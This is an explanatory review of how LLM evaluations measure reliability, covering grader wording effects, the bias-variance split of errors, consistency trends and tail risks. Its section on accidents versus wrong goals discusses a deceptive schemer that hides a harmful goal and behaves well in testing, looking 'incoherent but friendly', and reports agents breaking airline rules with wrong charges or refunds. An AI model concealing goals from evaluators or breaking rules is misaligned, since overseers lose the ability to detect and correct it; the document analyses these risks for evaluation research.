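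Replacing a fixed rule with a model as grader could make scores depend on the wording of the grader's prompt instead. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models as graders on 880 items. Each item came with two versions of the grading instructions, for example asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate", and the graders received each version twice. To isolate the effect of wording, they subtracted each grader's agreement with itself on identical instructions from its agreement across the two versions.

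| Grading task | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Only the first two losses were clearly above the researchers' threshold of 2 points after they allowed for similarities between models from the same company. The coherence task is harder because a move from 3 to 4 on its scale counts as a disagreement, but it still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced the scale to two grades. They did not have anyone independent check that the instructions in each pair require the same judgement, but they printed all the instructions so that readers can check.

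Repeating each prompt greatly changes how the results are interpreted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave different coherence ratings under the two wordings on 38% of the summaries, but it also changed its rating 33% of the time when the instructions were identical. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave such inconsistent graders out of the averages in the table, because their ratings already vary so much under identical instructions that rewording can lower agreement only a little further. Brittlebench and the tests by Faghih and colleagues do not repeat prompts as a control.

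In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two older OpenAI models as graders and had them choose the better of two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the grader's own majority verdict. A second version of the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary grading, because Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality. The second figure also comes from only 20 runs per version, so the majority could have changed by chance when a grader was almost evenly split.

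These results do not refute Hua and colleagues, because their grader had an easier task. It received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same, whereas the graders in *JudgeSense* had to judge truth or quality without a reference answer. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same accuracies when they repeated their ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, though they did not vary the wording of the grader's instructions. Model graders therefore seem dependable enough for paraphrase tests on questions with known answers. When scores for summaries or letters to customers change with the wording of the prompt, a tester first has to rule out the grader as the cause.

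### Wording in creative tasks

For open-ended requests, the effect of wording depends on which property of the answer the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas but only 4% of the variance in their number. Rewording a request may therefore produce more original ideas, but switching models or running the same prompt again would probably do more to increase their number.

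## Consistent errors and inconsistent errors

If a question has only one right answer, a model that changes its answer between runs must be wrong on some of them, while a model that never changes its answer may be right every time or wrong every time. In statistics, bias is the part of an error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Researchers disagree about whether bias or variance will dominate when more capable models fail, and about what that would mean for safety.

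### Bias and variance of a fixed model

Traditionally, researchers estimate bias and variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the same idea to one finished model that answers each question many times. Its error then splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's single answers and its average answer. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

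error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For a whole benchmark, the tester adds up the variance and the error over all questions before dividing.

Suppose an exam has a question about what an airline owes a passenger. The options are cash, a voucher, another flight or nothing, and cash is correct. The tester writes each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0).

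Model D always picks the voucher, (0, 1, 0, 0), so its squared distance from the right answer is always 1² + 1² = 2. All of this error is bias, because every answer equals the average answer. Model E picks each option a quarter of the time, so its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The squared distance from this average to the right answer is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75, which is the bias. The squared distance from the average to any single answer is also 0.75, so half of Model E's error is variance. The table adds two more cases.

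| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the voucher (Model D) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each wrong option a third of the time | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Each option a quarter of the time (Model E) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cash 80% of the time, otherwise the voucher | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

A model that is never right can have variance, because its wrong answers can differ. The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence, although it is by far the most accurate. This calculation uses the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and report that both versions show the same patterns.

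The calculation is simpler for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes a task with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that task is p. Over a benchmark, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would succeed if repeated. That chance is 0 for Model A, which always fails the same tasks, and 0.8 for Model B, which solves every task 80% of the time. On the curve that Wang fitted to real models, the chance is 0.4 at the same accuracy.

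Error-incoherence can therefore rise while a model improves. If a model goes from passing a test 50% of the time to 90% of the time, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The model has become more accurate and more predictable, even though a larger share of its remaining error is random.

Scoring can also inflate the number of consistent errors. If the answer key is wrong, or too strict about wording, a model that gives a correct answer every time appears to have a bias. About 30% of the 52 consistent wrong answers in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* were right but differed from the key in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

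In programming, different mistakes can cause the same test to fail and so count as the same error. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated attempts by coding agents at the same tasks. Of the four models, Claude varied least in the number of steps it took, but its code changes varied more from run to run than those of GPT-5 or Llama 4. A measure that records only which tests failed would miss this variation.

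### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, programming problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, and questions about the models' own behaviour, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

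The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. On the two exams, they did three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there reflects differences between prompts as well as between runs. They also asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option, so a response could show uncertainty instead of a single choice. In a check with 100 runs per question, the averages for a whole benchmark settled at around 30 runs, although the figures for single questions may not.

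The main finding is that errors were less consistent when models wrote longer reasoning or took more actions. The researchers sorted the questions by average length, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length on the exams and the programming tasks. It also rose on the questions about the models' own behaviour, but the evidence there is weaker because, for the multiple-choice version, the researchers show only the question sets with a noticeable trend.

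Models write more on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy, so differences in difficulty between questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The association between longer reasoning and inconsistency does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. One critic points out that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Inconsistency could also cause longer reasoning, since a model that wavers between two options may write more as a result.

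In the study's only experiment that deliberately changed the amount of reasoning, the effect was the opposite. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Testers can therefore still expect failures on long tasks to vary more between runs, but the earlier finding is not a reason to make models think less.

Another experiment found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which varies the amount of reasoning within the same model. Each model answered the questions of five benchmarks eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. On GPQA-Diamond, the smaller model's match rate rose from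 65% to 77%.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the other nine gave the same result.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they measure different things. Reasoning can reduce a model's mistakes to one repeated mistake and still raise its error-incoherence. Suppose that a model without reasoning guesses evenly among the airline question's four options, and that with reasoning it picks cash, the right answer, 60% of the time and the voucher 40% of the time. Two wrong answers would match a third of the time without reasoning and every time with it. Error-incoherence would still rise from 0.5 to 0.6, because switching between a right answer and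 a wrong one also counts as variance.

### Whether larger models fail less consistently

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how much Qwen3-32B wrote about them, and tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models were more accurate on every group, and their remaining errors on the easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but the Llama 3 models did not.

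On short factual questions, consistent errors seem harder to remove than inconsistent ones by making a model larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. They took each model's greedy answer and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, which fits the result for easy MMLU questions.

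A stronger agent can also fail more consistently than a weaker one. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.5% of the questions correctly, and 61% of its errors came on questions where it took at most two different sequences of actions. Llama 3.1 70B answered 73.7% correctly, and 25% of its errors were of this kind.

The clearest evidence for the opposite trend comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

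The conditions in this experiment are very different from those in which a chatbot fails. The largest network had about 5 million parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model in the study. The networks also used greedy decoding, so the variance must have come from the different starting points, whereas elsewhere in the study variance means that a model gives different answers to the same question.

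The study also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single goal. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. The survey measures the impressions of 11 people and provides little evidence about how models fail.

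The study's original summary stressed that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM argues in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this is selective, because in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments. In his view, the artificial task and the survey show a clear rise in incoherence, and only the result for language models is mixed. But that result is the most relevant evidence about how language models fail, so RobertM's argument is stronger here. The data still fit the narrower claim that scale alone does not reliably make errors more consistent.

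### Accidents or wrong goals

Many safety researchers worry that advanced AI will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues associate such failures with bias, because a system with a wrong goal would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome. They compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

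The researchers observe that errors are less consistent on longer tasks, and they expect future systems to take on longer tasks. They infer that advanced AI will more often fail through accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. They make an exception for wrong goals that come from training. If developers reward the wrong behaviour, a capable model will learn it consistently, so the researchers want more work on this problem.

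RobertM objects that the word "incoherence" makes the result sound more reassuring than it is. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent undermines itself and achieves little, but in the study the word refers only to the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, more than 99.9% of its error would be variance, but it would hardly ever fail. Its high incoherence score would be no evidence that it was unable to pursue a harmful goal effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

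Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but defended the other case. He argued that if nearly all of a model's error is variance, any goal it pursues against its training will differ between copies and change over time, which is safer than one stable wrong goal. His argument is reasonable for failures that the tests can detect, but it does not address the complaint that readers could mistake a statement about rare errors for one about a model's general ability to pursue goals.

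The researchers have since changed their wording. One of them replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", though its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still uses "incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

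A second dispute is whether exam errors reveal anything about a model's goals. A model that always picks the same wrong option in chemistry probably has a misconception rather than a wrong goal. RobertM similarly attributes the small networks' large bias on the artificial task to a lack of ability. The researchers write that they do not believe the training objectives for their tasks were meaningfully wrong. Their tests therefore contained little of the kind of bias they consider most worrying. The questions about being disconnected are more relevant to goals, but the answers are self-reports, which may differ from what the model does.

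Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured on small systems often continue in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This is a fair defence of the method, but it supports the conclusion less well, because the trend with model size differs between experiments and it is unclear which trend to extrapolate.

The hardest case for the study is a deceptive schemer, a model that hides a harmful goal until it can act on it. RobertM wrote that the paper largely excludes this possibility by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted, which the framework would classify as bias. He is right about the classification, but the bias would appear only in a test where the model acted on its goal. A schemer that behaved well throughout testing would make only ordinary mistakes, so its measured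 error could be mostly variance and, as RobertM noted in a later comment, it could look incoherent but friendly.

Another critic accepts the main finding but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure:

- The model loses track of an instruction or warning that it read much earlier in the task.
- It never looks for information that would have revealed a danger, although one question or search would have been enough.
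- It has the relevant information and still makes a harmful choice, because its training left a gap or a conflict between principles.

To separate them, the critic proposes repeating failed runs with the important information restated just before the decision. If the model then acted correctly, the failure was of the first kind. If giving the model an explicit option to ask for more information fixed the failure, it was of the second kind. Any remaining failures would be of the third kind. The critic expects lost information to explain most failures on long tasks, but has not run the experiment.

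Some evidence suggests that different kinds of failure recur at very different rates. *CausalDS* (2026) gave AI agents data analysis problems about cause and effect and ran each one three times. A data science mistake that appeared in one run appeared in all three 51.9% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a reasoning mistake and 8.3% for a tool or software failure. A single figure for error-incoherence would average over these differences, even though a developer would fix a flawed method and an unreliable tool in different ways.

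### Why low variance is not evidence of safety

A developer can lower a model's variance without making it any less biased. If the software averages E independent answers, the expected result is the same as for one answer, so the bias does not change. The variance of an average of E independent values is 1/E of the variance of one value. Total error therefore becomes

bias² + variance/E.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers, and compared ten groups of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

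The model that never picks cash spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options. Averaging ten of its answers would lower the variance from 0.67 to 0.07 and error-incoherence from 0.33 to about 0.05, but the system would still never recommend the right answer. Averaging is also often impractical for agents, because an agent that has already sent a payment cannot average it with nine other attempts.

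Model D would meet a limit on variance alone, and every passenger with this problem would then receive a voucher instead of cash. Model E would exceed the same limit, although it gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

Tests of medical knowledge provide some evidence that this concern applies to real models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts, and how prone they were to physician-confirmed mistakes. Across 440 combinations of model and concept, more consistent models were more prone to these mistakes than others with similar scores on medical benchmarks. The statistical evidence for this link was only moderately strong (p = 0.036) after accounting for similarities between results from the same model. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where mistakes would occur. The result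 contradicts the assumption that the more consistent of two models is the safer choice, but it does not show that consistency causes mistakes.

Consistent errors can be easier to find before release than random ones, because one run is enough if the test includes the right situation and a reliable answer key. After release, customers often have no answer key, and some monitoring systems instead check whether repeated answers disagree. Tan and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to science questions. It rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than guessing.

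A second model may catch errors that repeated runs of the first model miss. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector, which combines signals from inside the original model with signals from a second model given the same answer. This raised the detection score for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in science from 79% to 87%. The advantage may shrink as models improve. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models made errors that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

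## Whether consistency improves as accuracy rises

Language models have become much more accurate since 2024, but Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that their consistency had improved only slightly. The apparent size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers scored the results.

### What the Princeton study measured

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. According to the group's page on the benchmark, some answer keys required flight cancellations that the airline's own policy forbids.

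Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is how far repeated runs agree in their outcomes, their actions and their use of resources.
- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered details such as date formats.
- Predictability is how well an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence (as a fraction) and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
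- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are, as judged by GPT-4o.

Overall reliability is the plain average of the first three.

The group publishes its results on a website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku (early 2024) to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026), while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026, the tracker listed no OpenAI or Anthropic models newer than these two, so the results do not cover the leading models of that time.

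### Steadier successes and steady failures

Outcome consistency barely rose on the airline tasks. The table uses the tracker's scores for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores fit only three runs per task. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no number of successes in 130 runs rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, the scores also determine how many tasks had both successes and failures.

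| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tasks with mixed results, out of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Chance that another run fails after a success | 44% | 13% | 8% |

The last row can be calculated from the others. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 16 runs, and comparing each with the two other runs of the same task gives 32 comparisons. The other run failed in 14 of them.

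Outcome consistency improved very little over two years of development, but Claude 3 Haiku scores well on this measure mainly because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time. The improvement is large if the airline measures how often an agent that handled a request correctly once does so again. The study lists GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning as a separate entry, so part of the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 may come from different reasoning settings.

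The airline test is also too small to show whether outcome consistency improved. With 26 tasks, each consistency score has a standard error of roughly 0.07, about as large as the difference between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. The true difference could be zero or twice as large as the measured one.

GAIA has more tasks and shows more clearly that accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. On the tracker's GAIA page, the four agents with accuracy above 68% have outcome consistency of 0.83 or 0.84, but Claude 3 Haiku also has 0.84 with an accuracy of only 12.9%. The agents in between, with accuracies from 26% to 63%, range from 0.58 to 0.82. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.8% against 52.5%) but less consistent (0.60 against 0.73).

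Among Google's models, outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of this increase comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less total variance. Run variance made up about a quarter of the total for both models, so they were about equally consistent relative to their accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure could also explain the pattern, since smaller models fail more tasks on every run. The results by difficulty fit this second explanation, because some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, which they rarely solved.

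Costs also vary more on open-ended work. GPT-5.5's average coefficient of variation was about 17% on the airline tasks (a resource score of 0.84) and about 49% on GAIA (a score of 0.61). On harder GAIA tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions, and most models' costs became less predictable.

### Confidence, changed conditions and broken rules

If an agent's confidence were informative, the airline could let it settle the requests it was sure about and send the rest to staff. This depends on calibration and discrimination. When a calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. The airline needs discrimination to decide which requests to send to staff. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

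The study found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. On the tracker's page for Google's models, for example, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

The better calibration may have little to do with agents knowing when they are right. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 79.2% of its GAIA runs and had a calibration of 0.79, so it scored no better than if it had always claimed certainty. But on the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 had a calibration of 0.89, well above its accuracy, and a discrimination of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.2.

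Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, and many lost no accuracy. Rewording the task reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools allow only a few valid actions however a passenger phrases a request, whereas a small change in a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search. Their score compares only total accuracy before and after rewording, so it misses changes on individual tasks when gains and losses cancel out.

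Safety improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 airline runs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for GPT-5.5. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. These counts rely on GPT-4o's judgments, and the difference between 4 and 5 is too small to rank the two newer models.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Reliability improved less than accuracy, but the raw gains of 16 and 63 points exaggerate the gap because reliability started much higher. Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability was already 0.69, so a later model could gain at most 0.31. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.16, about half of that. Accuracy rose from Haiku's 16.7% to Gemini's 80.0%, about three quarters of the possible gain.

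The equal weights hide large differences between the parts:

| Part of the overall score | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Robustness started so high that it could hardly rise. Predictability accounts for most of the gain in the overall score, but it depends heavily on accuracy, since an agent that always claims certainty gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The researchers are therefore wrong to describe this measure as independent of raw accuracy. Consistency improved least, so the claim of slow progress is strongest there, although an agent that fails the same way every time also counts as consistent. The overall score excludes safety, which improved a great deal on the airline tasks.

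The settings may also have favoured older models. The reasoning models, which include many of the newer ones, ran at their default temperature instead of 0, so random sampling may have made their runs vary more. The effect could be small, because other experiments found that agents varied as much between runs at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures.

Each benchmark also used only one harness, and flaws in that software can look like properties of the model. On GAIA, a missing component made the agents fail every task with an Excel file. Agents could also find the correct answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Both flaws could inflate consistency, because an agent would look consistently wrong with the first and consistently right with the second. The group fixed these problems for the final version.

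The final version also corrects the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. The old formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, which made agents look more erratic than they were. Outcome consistencies in an older version of the airline results range from 0.31 to 0.77 and are not directly comparable with the current ones. The group says its general conclusion still holds after the correction.

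### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. They are answering the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept that a model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain every time. But current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models reach perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Models A and B do.

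Accuracy begins to constrain consistency well below 100%. Outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.64 at 90% accuracy or 0.81 at 95%. The point about harder benchmarks is also weaker for a customer whose tasks stay the same. Refund requests do not get harder each year, so an agent could become dependable at them long before it masters the newest benchmark. GPT-6 Astra may be close to dependable on some computer work, since only 2 of the 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun* gave mixed results.

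But high accuracy doesn't make the remaining errors easy to find. An airline agent that handles 100,000 requests with 99% accuracy still gets 1,000 wrong. If it reports 100% confidence every time, its predictability score is 0.99, yet staff can't use its confidence to find those errors. The objection is fairly strong for consistency on a stable, well-tested job, but weak for discrimination (whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) and for the harm each error causes.

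### How the required success rate changes the feasible task

Another way to compare capability with reliability is to measure how long tasks can get before an agent's success rate drops below a chosen level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this mostly with software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% length as the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% length as the time at which it crosses 80%.

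A simple model shows why the 80% length is shorter. Suppose that an agent has the same chance c of a fatal mistake at every step. It completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. The longest task that it completes with probability p therefore has

n = ln p / ln(1 − c)

steps. Dividing the 80% length by the 50% length cancels c and leaves ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. With a 1% chance of failure per step, the agent completes 69 steps half the time and 22 steps 80% of the time. For a success rate of 99%, it can take only one step.

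| Required success rate | Share of the 50% length | Feasible task if the 50% length is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

The same calculation gives some support to the redundancy objection. If the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time grows from 1 hour to 10 hours, its success rate on a one-hour task rises from 50% to 93%. More capable agents are thus more reliable on old tasks, though customers may respond by assigning longer ones.

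Real agents need not follow this rule. They can notice and repair some mistakes, and one wrong assumption can make later mistakes more likely. METR does not assume a constant chance of failure. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the length at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% length and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% length is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is 0.32 of the 50% length if β is about 1.2, but only 0.25 if β is 1 and 0.10 if β is 0.6.

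METR's measurements from early 2026 suggest a ratio below 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. Its 80% length was about 1 hour and 10 minutes. METR's confidence interval for its 50% length ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The low end of that interval gives the highest ratio, about 0.23.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the updated set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR calls measurements above 16 hours on this set unreliable. In November 2026, using new, harder tasks, METR reported 50% lengths of up to 27 hours for public models. Under the constant-chance rule, the matching 80% length would be about 9 hours, but the early 2026 figures suggest that the rule may be too optimistic.

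A low ratio does not necessarily mean an agent is erratic. METR's curve predicts the success rate over many tasks of similar length, so it cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. If some short tasks require a skill the agent lacks, it will fail those tasks on every run, and its 80% length will be short even if its run variance is zero.

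## Rare and severe failures

Severe failures, such as an airline's agent publishing the records of every passenger, are usually rare. Two models can have the same mean accuracy and the same variance even if only one risks such a failure.

### Equal variance and unequal harm

Suppose the airline compares two models by the cost of their mistakes per request, in hundreds of dollars. Model F costs 0 or 2 with equal chance. Model G costs about 0.97 almost every time and 32.6 once in a thousand requests. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Model F's cost is always 1 away from the mean. Model G's cost is nearly always within 0.04 of the mean, but once in a thousand requests it is 31.6 away, which adds 31.6² × 0.001, or about 1, to the variance.

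The airline has to look at the tail of the loss distribution to tell the two apart. A quantile is the loss that a given share of outcomes does not exceed, so 99% of losses are at or below the 99th percentile. The table also gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes.

| Measure | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 0.97 |
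| CVaR, worst 10% | 2 | 1.28 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2 | 4.13 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 2 | 32.6 |

Model G looks safer at the 99th percentile because its large losses lie beyond that point, and a quantile doesn't measure the size of losses beyond it. CVaR includes those losses, but the comparison depends on the fraction of worst outcomes it averages. Model F is worse over the worst 10% of outcomes and Model G over the worst 1%, and the ranking reverses at about 3%. A limit on CVaR therefore means little unless it specifies the fraction.

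Measuring the worst small fraction of runs takes a lot of data. In a test with 1,000 runs, the worst 0.1% is a single run. Model G would also have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing the test without a large loss. Its recorded losses would then all be 0.97, so it would appear to have a lower mean loss than Model F and zero variance.

A worst-of-k score needs fewer runs. The tester runs each task k times, keeps the worst result and averages these results over the tasks. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health with marking criteria written by doctors, and reported this score under the name worst-at-k. Scores fell substantially as k rose to 16, even for o3, the best model in OpenAI's comparison.

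Some of that fall is automatic, since the lowest of 16 marks can't be higher than the average. A low mark can also mean that an answer left out useful advice, not that it gave dangerous advice. And 16 runs will usually miss very rare failures. The expected largest loss in 16 runs is 2.0 for Model F and about 1.5 for Model G, because only 1.6% of 16-run groups include one of Model G's large losses. Worst-of-16 would therefore favour Model G, even though its rare failures are more severe.

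Many risk assessments multiply the probability of a failure by its severity to get the expected loss, and Rabanser and colleagues use such a product in their safety score. This treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, since the expected loss is $10 in both cases. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick objected to the product for this reason in their 1981 paper *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They defined risk as a list of things that can go wrong, each with its probability and consequences, so that a reader can still see which risks are rare and ruinous.

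### What a clean test shows

If a model fails with probability p on each run, the probability that it completes n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

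Whether that is enough depends on how many people use the model. The table converts the bound into daily failures for a service that handles ten million requests a day.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

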